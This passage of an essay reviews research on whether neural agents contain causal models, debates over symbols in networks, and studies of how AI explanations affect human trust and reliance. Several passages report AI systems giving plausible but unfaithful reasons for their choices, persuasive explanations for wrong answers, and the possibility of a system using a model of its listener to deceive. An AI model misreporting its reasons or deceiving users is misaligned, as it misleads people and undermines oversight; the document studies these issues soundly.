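Suppose the car waits when q is above 0.625 and overtakes when q is below. At 0.625 the two actions must be equally good, so p = 1/(2q) = 0.8. A similar test with a red light might give 0.2. The examiner would then know from the car's decisions alone that the light affects whether the truck moves, and by how much. Richens and Everitt's algorithm uses the same idea to recover the whole causal model.

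The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its success. Waiting does not make the truck move, for example. Richens and Everitt use this assumption mainly to simplify the proof and expect the result to hold without it.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent adapts to changes in every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe. It may know what has changed, which makes its task easier.
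- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem covers agents with some regret. If the regret is small, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, and the model may lack weak causal links. Conversely, a third theorem shows that an agent with an approximate causal model has enough information to find good decisions after such changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

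### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem is conditional, and it does not show that any existing network adapts well enough to meet the condition. Someone who holds the symbolic view can accept the theorem and conclude that networks, because they lack causal models, will fail to adapt to some change. The dispute is then easier to settle, because it rests on a prediction about what networks can do rather than a claim about what they contain.

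When the condition holds, the agent's decisions determine the causal model, but an examiner has to run many tests to recover it. The agent need not contain a part that looks like a causal graph, and the proof does not imply that the agent could describe the model to a passenger.

The recovered model also reaches only Pearl's second level, intervention, whereas explaining a particular choice requires a counterfactual. It models the environment rather than the agent's own decision process, so a self-driving car with an excellent model of traffic might still misreport why it waited.

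The theorem does not imply that the washing machine system has a causal model of the world, although the system's choice has a causal explanation. The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. That assumption fails here because the system sees every attribute that affects its score, so the same rule gives the best choice whatever mix of machines the shop stocks.

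### Agents that can pursue many goals

The first theorem doesn't cover most robots and game-playing programs, because their actions change the situations they face next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for such agents. The paper considers whether an agent can achieve many different goals in one environment, rather than whether it can adapt to changes in the environment.

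Their world model is a list of probabilities for what happens next, given the current state and the agent's action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and n is the length of the longest sequence the agent can handle. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of some change of state, someone who knows only how the agent behaves can estimate it with an error of at most:

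√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a change happens half the time and the agent has δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed. Observing many such choices narrows down the probabilities.

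Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which suggests that the result does not depend on near-perfect agents.

They also proved that an agent needs no such model if it only pursues outcomes that immediately follow its first action. Even an agent that can achieve every goal may know less about causes than one that adapts to changes. If two features of a situation are linked, the agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other, unless someone may interfere with one of them.

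The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, which a car behind a truck cannot do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims that the conclusion holds without this assumption. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour encodes a world model. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or in what sense the agent knows the model's contents.

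### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Good predictions in an unchanging setting are a much weaker sign of a causal model. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would make the same advance.

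A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. Researchers then gave it a small amount of data on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them.

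The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit each sample. The program found a different formula each time, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

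This result is consistent with the theorems because the network had learned to predict orbits in a world where nobody intervened. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had not learned about forces partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, as if it were a word. Before training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. The network therefore misjudged distances and could not work out a force that depends on them.

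Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions it could use. They applied linear probes to its internal activity to find out which quantities it had learned. A score of 1 means the probe recovers a quantity perfectly.

| Quantity | Network that saw 100 past positions | Network that saw 2 past positions |
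|---|---|---|
| Shape of the orbit | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Gravitational force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network that saw a long history seems to have worked like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and extending it, but the one that saw only two positions seems to have worked more like Newton, calculating motion from forces. The ellipse method gave better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so choosing the most accurate predictor would have meant choosing the network with the poorer account of causes.

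The two networks should behave differently after an intervention. If a collision knocked a planet off course, the first network would fit a single ellipse to positions from before and after the collision, while the second would need only the two latest positions. Testing this would give better evidence than the probes, which cannot show that the network uses the information they detect. The actual test was also easier than the original because the central mass was always the same, and limiting the network to two positions strongly steered it toward the form of Newton's law. Even so, the test shows that a network can represent something close to a force without symbolic rules, and that accurate predictions alone do not reveal whether it has done so.

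Evidence from the board game Othello is similarly mixed. Richens and Everitt describe an earlier study in which a network learned to predict legal moves and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers changed that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike those in training. Vafa and colleagues taught Othello networks new tasks from only 100 examples, and the networks often treated the same board differently depending on the moves that had led to it. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves.

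The Othello networks had still learned something useful about the board. After further training, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves identified which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that had not first learned to predict moves. The two studies are compatible if the network represents the board well enough to find legal moves but does not use that representation in every new task.

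### Causal questions put to language models

Unlike these small networks, language models were trained on a great deal of text about causes. Richens and Everitt note that by 2023 language models had achieved the best results on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about how they did it. Zečević and colleagues called them "causal parrots", which may talk about causality without being causal.

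Part of the problem is that the training text may already contain answers to the questions. A model can generate the statement that smoking causes cancer because many people have written it. The text may even answer a question about an intervention, such as what would happen to cancer rates if everyone stopped smoking. A correct answer would therefore not show that the model can work out the effects of an intervention its training text doesn't cover.

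To make recall less useful, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments. They also gave the size of the gravitational force at ten of those moments, without calling it a force, and asked the models to predict it at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. The models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. The task also required the models to recognise a known law in a list of numbers, not to predict what an intervention would change.

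Questions about a model's own behaviour are harder for it to answer from memory. Qwen3-8B was trained to predict how its answers would change without a hint. Its predictions are therefore evidence that a language model can correctly answer counterfactual questions without having read the answers, though only about the kinds of change it was trained to consider.

Felin and Holweg raise a more general objection that no test score would answer. They argue that language models only relate inputs to outputs, whereas people bring causal theories to what they observe. Kempt and Lavie (2026) discuss this argument in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* and accept that the two processes differ and that language models' reasoning is brittle. But they point out that newer models write out intermediate steps, test them and correct their own mistakes, which they think counts as a form of reasoning. In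 their view, this shows that symbolic reasoning is unnecessary for many tasks that people once thought required it.

Their argument is convincing about solving problems but less convincing about causes, because a model can correct a mistake in a sum without representing what causes anything. Felin and Holweg's argument is also incomplete, because a relation between inputs and outputs can encode a causal model if the inputs include interventions, as the theorem on adaptable agents shows.

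### Variables inside a language model

The other half of the symbolic view concerns what a network contains. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Meta's Llama3-70B works out an abstract rule from examples. It describes three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text.

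Suppose the model reads "lorn pim lorn", "dax wug dax" and then "fep kiz". The words are meaningless, but in each complete example the third word repeats the first, so the right continuation is "fep".

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn each word into a variable that represents its role. "Fep" becomes X and "kiz" becomes Y, just as "dax" and "wug" did.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. The earlier examples went X, Y, X, so the next variable is X.
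3. In the later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that X currently stands for, and the model writes "fep".

If this is correct, X has most of the properties of a symbol. It stands for any word in that role, and the model can combine it with other variables in a pattern. An interchange intervention can test the account by copying the result of the second stage from a text in which the third word repeats the second. The model should then write "kiz", not a word from the other text, because the copied state is supposed to represent a role rather than a word.

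*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) investigated where such mechanisms come from by training networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few words and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. Whether the mechanisms emerged did not depend on assumptions built into the networks' design. This is direct evidence that a network can learn to process variables without a designer building that ability in, though the task was simple and consisted entirely of rules.

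The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that Chen and colleagues found discrete states inside language models solving multi-digit arithmetic problems. Such claims need the same removal test that cast doubt on Llama's supposed carry variable.

These results cast doubt on the claim that learned networks contain nothing like symbols, but they don't show that the variables represent causes. Continuing a text pattern such as "X, Y, X" requires no knowledge of what would happen if something changed. The results also leave open whether networks use such variables when they answer causal questions.

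### Behaviour that no longer proves the presence of symbols

For decades, the main evidence that the human mind uses symbols was what people could do. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds thoughts from reusable symbols has this ability automatically, but the neural networks of the time did not.

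In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks now have, to a comparable degree, three abilities that researchers used as evidence for symbols. The first is combining familiar parts in new ways, as when an image generator draws a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. The second is producing structures that the system has never encountered. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. The third is learning a rule from a few examples, which networks can do after practising on many similar learning problems.

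They conclude that such behaviour can no longer show that the human mind works with symbols. The same reasoning weakens Saba's argument that only a robot with general definitions can handle new calculations. If a learned network can also handle new cases, a system's success or failure at them doesn't reveal what is inside it.

Griffiths and colleagues note, however, that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems produced, including human language, mathematics and computer code. Symbols may therefore be essential for describing the problem that a network learned to solve, even if the network does not solve it by following symbolic rules. The researchers compare this with explaining how birds fly, where aerodynamics explains why flight is possible, and feathers and muscles explain how a bird does it.

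Networks do seem to have borrowed their abilities from people who use symbols, as a defender of the symbolic view might point out, but people learn from symbol users too. Networks still need far more language to learn from than people do. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner experiences between 10 million and 100 million words, while language models are trained on trillions. Models trained on a human amount of text have much less impressive abilities.

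Networks are also less consistent than rule-based programs. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can alter how a language model responds to a dangerous request, so a rule that a network usually follows may not explain a particular choice. People are inconsistent too, and sometimes judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion.

### Whether symbol manipulation must be built in

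Gary Marcus and his critics disagree about what to conclude from such failures. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun describe the dispute as being about whether designers have to build symbol manipulation into a system or the system can learn it. They write that Marcus thinks an underlying symbolic logic supports causal reasoning, language and the ability to recognise the same object over time, so he recommends adding a hand-built symbol-manipulation module to a network that recognises patterns.

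They attribute to Marcus the view that a system without symbol manipulation at the start will never acquire it. This sounds stronger than what he wrote, since he allowed that a system might learn its symbols. The two views are compatible if a system can learn which symbols to use but needs built-in machinery to apply rules to them. Similarly, an infant might learn the word "dog" but be born with the ability to combine words.

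Browning and LeCun reply that symbol manipulation is itself a learned skill. In their view, people and animals get by mostly with non-symbolic abilities, such as imagining what might happen and choosing the best outcome. Humans later invented symbols, including maps and rituals as well as words, to coordinate what they did together. People who calculate in their heads would then be copying practices they first learned in public. This view supports the idea of a symbolic interface, since it treats symbols primarily as tools for communication.

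Browning and LeCun also think that a separate symbolic module could do harm by forcing all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They do not oppose research on such systems, and concede that the language models of the time, such as GPT-3, manipulated symbols unreliably. Marcus concluded from these failures that the models were not reasoning with symbols at all, while Browning and LeCun thought better training could overcome them.

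Later evidence favours Browning and LeCun's view that networks can learn to manipulate symbols. The networks that developed symbolic mechanisms from scratch are hard to reconcile with the claim that the ability must be present from the start. But the evidence does not show that learned mechanisms can be as reliable as a program that applies its rules exactly, so a designer who needs a guarantee still has a good reason to build in such a program.

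### Three meanings of "symbol"

People disagree partly because they use "symbol" to mean different things. It might refer to something in a separate program, in a network's internal state or in a conversation.

| Where the symbols are | Whether learned networks have them | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate module that follows rules | Not unless a designer adds one | Such a module can guarantee exact rule-following, but networks can show much rule-like behaviour without it |
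| In discrete, reusable states inside the network | Some seem to, in narrow tasks | Networks can learn such states, but nobody has shown that causal knowledge requires them |
| In words and other signs used in public | Language models do | People need them to understand explanations, but a word does not prove that a matching state exists inside |

The symbolic argument works only if a single meaning of "symbol" makes all its premises true. If symbols must belong to a separate module, ordinary networks have none, but there is then little reason to believe that only symbols can represent causes, since neural causal models can answer what-if questions with learned equations. If a discrete state inside a network counts as a symbol, the premise that networks have no symbols looks false for at least some language models. If public words count, every language model has symbols, so the argument no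 longer applies to the systems it is most often used against.

On the strongest version of the symbolic view, which uses the second meaning, a network can represent causes only to the extent that it has developed discrete, reusable states for them. This is a serious hypothesis, but if it is true, a learned network might still be able to explain itself, contrary to the original argument.

### An experiment to separate a module from learned states

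Griffiths and colleagues call for tasks that distinguish symbolic from non-symbolic processing better than existing tasks do. One possibility is to describe an imaginary machine with made-up parts, so that a system could not rely on anything it had read before. The description might say that the blick switches on the dax, the dax switches on the wug, and nothing else can switch on the dax or the wug. The system would then have to say whether the wug is on when the blick is on but someone holds the dax off. The correct answer is no, although the blick and the wug are normally on together.

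Researchers could train two systems on the same set of such machines. One would be an ordinary network, and the other would pass each description to a separate module that applies causal rules. They would test both on new words, longer chains and kinds of intervention absent from training. If the system with the module succeeded and the network kept failing no matter how varied its training was, that would support the claim that causal reasoning needs a separate module.

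If the network succeeded, researchers would look inside it for a state that records what controls the wug. Copying in that state from a description in which the blick controls the wug directly should change the answer to yes. It should also change the answers to other questions that depend on the same link, such as whether removing the dax would matter, which would show that the state is reusable. To find out whether the state is discrete, researchers could move it gradually from one value to the other and check whether all those answers switch at the same point. Removing the state should make the network fail.

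A network that passed all these checks would have learned symbols for causal links without a separate module. If the network instead reasoned correctly about new machines using states that change gradually and have no fixed identity, causal reasoning of this kind would need neither a module nor discrete states.

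## What people who work with an AI need from its explanations

An air traffic controller working with an AI has to decide whether to follow its advice about two converging aircraft. In *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 articles on what people want to know about AI systems, with controllers and pilots in mind. Developers mostly want to know how the model works inside. End users want to know about its results and behaviour, and they may accept the system more readily if they also know its limits and likely failures.

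Research on human teams supports the same conclusion. The DARPA review by Mueller and colleagues includes rules for machines that work on teams. Such a machine should be predictable, take direction, signal its status and intentions, and help maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that teammates share.

### Four uses of an explanation

A colleague might use an explanation to predict what the system will do next, spot an error, correct the system, or decide who is responsible for a bad result.

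People need the least from an explanation when they only want to predict what the system will do, because an association is often enough. An assistant in the shop can usually guess the system's next pick from the energy ratings, but not when a supplier sends a machine that is quiet but wasteful. To predict unfamiliar cases like that one, the assistant needs to know how noise affects the system's choice. Neither kind of knowledge has to be put into words. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's games got better at matching its moves without having names for the ideas behind them.

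People can often spot an error without knowing what caused it. Someone who hears machine B running can tell that its listed noise level of 70 dB is wrong, and a mathematician can check a proof without knowing why the program tried a particular lemma. They need evidence about the answer that they can inspect, often a figure, a source or an argument, though a photograph may be enough. A causal explanation matters more when nobody can check the answer directly, because a bad reason may then be the only sign of an error.

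To correct a system, a person needs to know what causes its behavior, because they have to change something that affects what it does. An employee who believes the false answer about energy might edit B's rating, and the system would still recommend A. To give the correction as an instruction, the employee also needs a word that the system connects with the right cause. A developer could instead retrain the system on better examples without naming the fault, but would then have to check what else the retraining changed.

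Who is responsible for a recommendation also depends on what caused it. If the system recommended A because someone entered the wrong noise figure for B, the fault may lie with that person. If the weights were badly chosen, it may lie with the developer. A list of good reasons to buy A would not help tell these cases apart. The people involved must also be able to state the explanation and dispute it, so it has to be in a language they share.

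None of the four uses requires the system to reason with symbols internally. Correction and responsibility usually require symbols in the sense of public words, but an engineer or a second program can supply the words.

### Warranted trust and appropriate reliance

A colleague who cannot check everything an AI system does has to trust it to some extent. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines this trust in terms of a contract, meaning an explicit or implicit expectation about what the system will do. A person trusts the system if they believe it can keep to the contract and accept the risk that it will not. The system is trustworthy if it can actually keep to the contract.

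Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished screen. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, so this user may often be right. But if engineers secretly made the predictions worse and left the screen alone, the user would trust the model just as much, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction. Under its definitions, warranted trust should mostly be appropriate, but appropriate trust need not be warranted.

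Under this definition, researchers can test whether people's trust is warranted by measuring it, making the system better or worse, and measuring it again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Most studies have not done this. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), average trust rose from 3.41 with little or no explanation to 3.99 with full explanations, but those scores alone cannot show whether the extra trust was warranted.

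Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In principle, explanations could help a great deal with this. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time. If an explanation shows a loan officer that the model is usually right about some applicants and usually wrong about others, the officer will know when to follow it, which makes the model useful even though it is no more accurate.

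### Causal explanations of a game-playing agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested whether causal explanations help people predict what an agent will do. The agent had learned by trial and error to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers drew a graph showing which variables affect which others, and through which actions. During the agent's training, a program estimated the size of each effect.

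The program answers a question such as "why not build barracks?" by following the graph from each action to the agent's goals and reporting where the two chains differ. In one example, it answers that the agent built supply depots because having more of them was more desirable, given the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

The 120 participants watched clips of the game and asked questions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction.

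| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Names of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so watching the game without explanations taught people little. People given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given relevant variables or no explanation. People given the more detailed version did not, although their average was close. None of the explanations had a significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer contact with the agent to develop, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player.

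The result supports causal explanation as an aid to prediction, but it does not show that the explanations were faithful. They described how actions affect the game. A simple rule based on the same causal model predicted the StarCraft agent's next action 94.7% of the time, but it predicted a simulated walking robot's next action only about 57% of the time. Even the higher accuracy shows only that the agent behaved as if it reasoned this way. People supplied the causal graph to explain moves that the agent had chosen without needing it.

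A small later study, *CausalXRL* (2026), also found that causal graphs helped people predict a game-playing agent's behaviour. Participants rated the graphs highly for trust, and one said the arrows made them more confident about predicting the agent's next moves. Such confidence is useful only if it falls when the graph is wrong, and ratings of a working system cannot show whether it does.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

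Many researchers had reported that explanations help people make better decisions with an AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with this evidence. In one earlier study, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI alone is more accurate than people working with it, anything that makes them defer to it more often will improve their results, and they would do even better if they always deferred to it.

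Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a short written argument for LSAT questions, and for reviews it highlighted the words or phrases that supported an answer.

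On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. When people also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence scores on any of the tasks.

The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Highlighting evidence for both possible labels when the AI was unsure made people less inclined to follow doubtful advice, but did not significantly improve their final decisions.

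These results leave open whether a faithful causal explanation would also mislead people. The AI's highlights came from LIME, whose fidelity can be very low. One of the researchers had adapted or written the LSAT arguments to support each answer, so they had no connection with the model's reasoning. The study shows what happens when people see a plausible case for a recommendation. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer might have exposed a bad reason, if readers could recognise it as bad.

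### Newer trials

Language models increase the danger of false trust because they can write a plausible case for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested reasoning traces, summaries of those traces and explanations written afterwards on people who could not check the solution. The traces and later explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, right or wrong. Only a two-part format, which the paper calls dual explanation, made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

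In an experiment on LSAT questions reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, explanations written by a language model made people more likely both to accept the AI's correct answers and to reject its incorrect ones.

| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
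| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers did worse than if they had always accepted them, whereas those who read the language model's explanations did 12.5 points better. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

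These two studies probably differ because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, so an explanation can help even if it gives no true account of how the AI reached its answer. Consistent with this, *PaperTrail* (2026) reports an earlier finding that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people may have turned to the evidence because they already distrusted the AI.

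A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people recognise errors.

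The score can still rise. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, a person follows 56 of the 80 right answers and overrules 8 of the 20 wrong ones, making 64 appropriate decisions. With explanations, the person follows 60 right answers and overrules 7 wrong ones, making 67. The score improves because the person agrees more often with a mostly reliable system, even though they catch fewer of its errors.

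### Teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, so its results depend less on the details of any one task than a single experiment's would. It compared each combination of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combinations did worse by about 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23). They tended to do better than the human alone when the human was the better performer, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was.

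Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. By late October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* covered 420 papers.

| Comparison | Older systems (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
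| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helps people on average, but people working with AI still tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison in 2026 uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The researchers also checked only a small sample of the agents' work themselves.

In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in several ways. Explanations could also produce this pattern mainly by persuading people to follow the AI. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI was the stronger of the two, and in those cases deferring to it more often improves results. They also found that dividing the work between people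 and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, but they report a link with explanations only for the comparison with people alone.

### People misreport their reasons too

People often cannot give a faithful account of their reasons, so it may seem unfair to ask a machine for one. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. A language model makes a similar mistake when it cites energy ratings to explain a choice because people often care about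 them.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

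These experiments make it hard to argue that nobody should work with a system that misreports its reasons, because the same rule would exclude most human colleagues. But they do not justify holding a machine only to the standard we apply to people, because a machine can be tested more directly. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many shoppers to detect the effect of position, since they could not erase one shopper's memory, move the stockings and run the same choice again. An engineer can do almost exactly that with a neural network, and can also change its internal state to test whether its self-reports are grounded in that state.

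When a colleague says she rejected a machine because of its noise, others can hold her to that reason. If she recommends a louder one tomorrow, they can ask her why, and she may change her mind or her policy. A language model's stated reason may not influence its next decision in this way unless its developers have built or trained the model so that it does.

Being able to inspect an AI system's internal states helps only those who have access to them. A hospital that buys a closed system may not have that access and may have to rely on the supplier's tests. Until someone runs those tests, users have no more reason to believe the system's explanation than a person's, and perhaps less, because they may know less about the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

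### When an explanation would take too long

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people will sometimes have to trust an AI because explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, willing and able to communicate perfectly. An explainer has to connect the new idea to something the listener already knows, and finding that connection takes time. For example, an engineer explaining a random forest to a doctor might begin with the mathematics, when comparing it to seeking several medical opinions would have worked at once.

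In their model, the explainer knows N concepts, of which the listener shares K, but does not know which ones. The explainer tries one concept after another until one is familiar. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is:

N / (K + 1)

If an explainer has 1,000 concepts and the listener shares 9 of them, the explainer needs 100 attempts on average to find a shared one. If the listener shares 99, the explainer needs 10. Each failed attempt also suggests that the two may share less than they thought. When time is short, they may reasonably give up before finding a concept they do share.

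The model helps explain why a fluent, accurate explanation can still fail. It is less convincing as a proof that trust is inevitable, because a good explainer does not try concepts blindly. A program can ask the doctor what she knows or, as in model reconciliation, start from what she expected. Truong and colleagues also use "explanation" for any justification that leads someone to accept a new idea, and answering "why A rather than B?" may require much less than that.

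Truong and colleagues warn that someone who accepts a conclusion on trust may be unable to adapt it to a new situation or pass it on properly. They also worry that language models will gain trust with easy but spurious explanations, and that people will then stop asking for better ones. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how a system that can model its listener's beliefs can use that model to deceive as well as to tailor an honest explanation.

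### Testing what the system does

People can also trust a system because it has performed well, as they trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system reasons and finding that this fits one's idea of good reasoning. People may be unable to form intrinsic trust even in a simple system. For example, a layperson may follow every step of a medical decision tree without knowing whether the steps are medically sound.

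Extrinsic trust can come from an expert's opinion, from the system's record in use or from specially designed tests. A test can check whether a system meets a particular contract, such as performing equally well for different groups of people. Testing avoids the risk that a persuasive explanation will hide poor performance, and it works for systems that nobody yet understands.

Test results are good evidence only if the tests resemble the cases the system will face, those cases don't change much over time, and the score measures what people care about. A washing machine recommender tested only on correct product data might pass and then fail when the database contains mistakes. Even when a colleague knows that a system is right 95% of the time, they still have to decide whether it is right in the case at hand.

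Test results can help with that decision if they show when the system fails. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence did as well as those who also saw explanations. The researchers had first adjusted the confidence scores for the reviews to better match how often the AI was right. A reliable warning may therefore be more useful than a plausible reason for deciding whether to follow advice. But it would not show what to correct or who was responsible, so performance tests can replace causal explanation for only some of a colleague's purposes.

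### What European law asks for

Someone refused a loan or a contract may be unable to see the system's record or test the system. European Union law gives such people some rights to an explanation. In the leading case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the score.

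The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the person assessed to understand and challenge the decision (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). According to CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied in practice, but need not publish the algorithm. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

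The phrase "in practice" means the company has to describe what happened to this person's data, so a merely plausible account is not enough. The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, and it does not require a complete causal model. An engineer can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation for a neural network too. The judgment also treats a bare mathematical formula as inadequate, so an entirely symbolic system would not automatically satisfy it.

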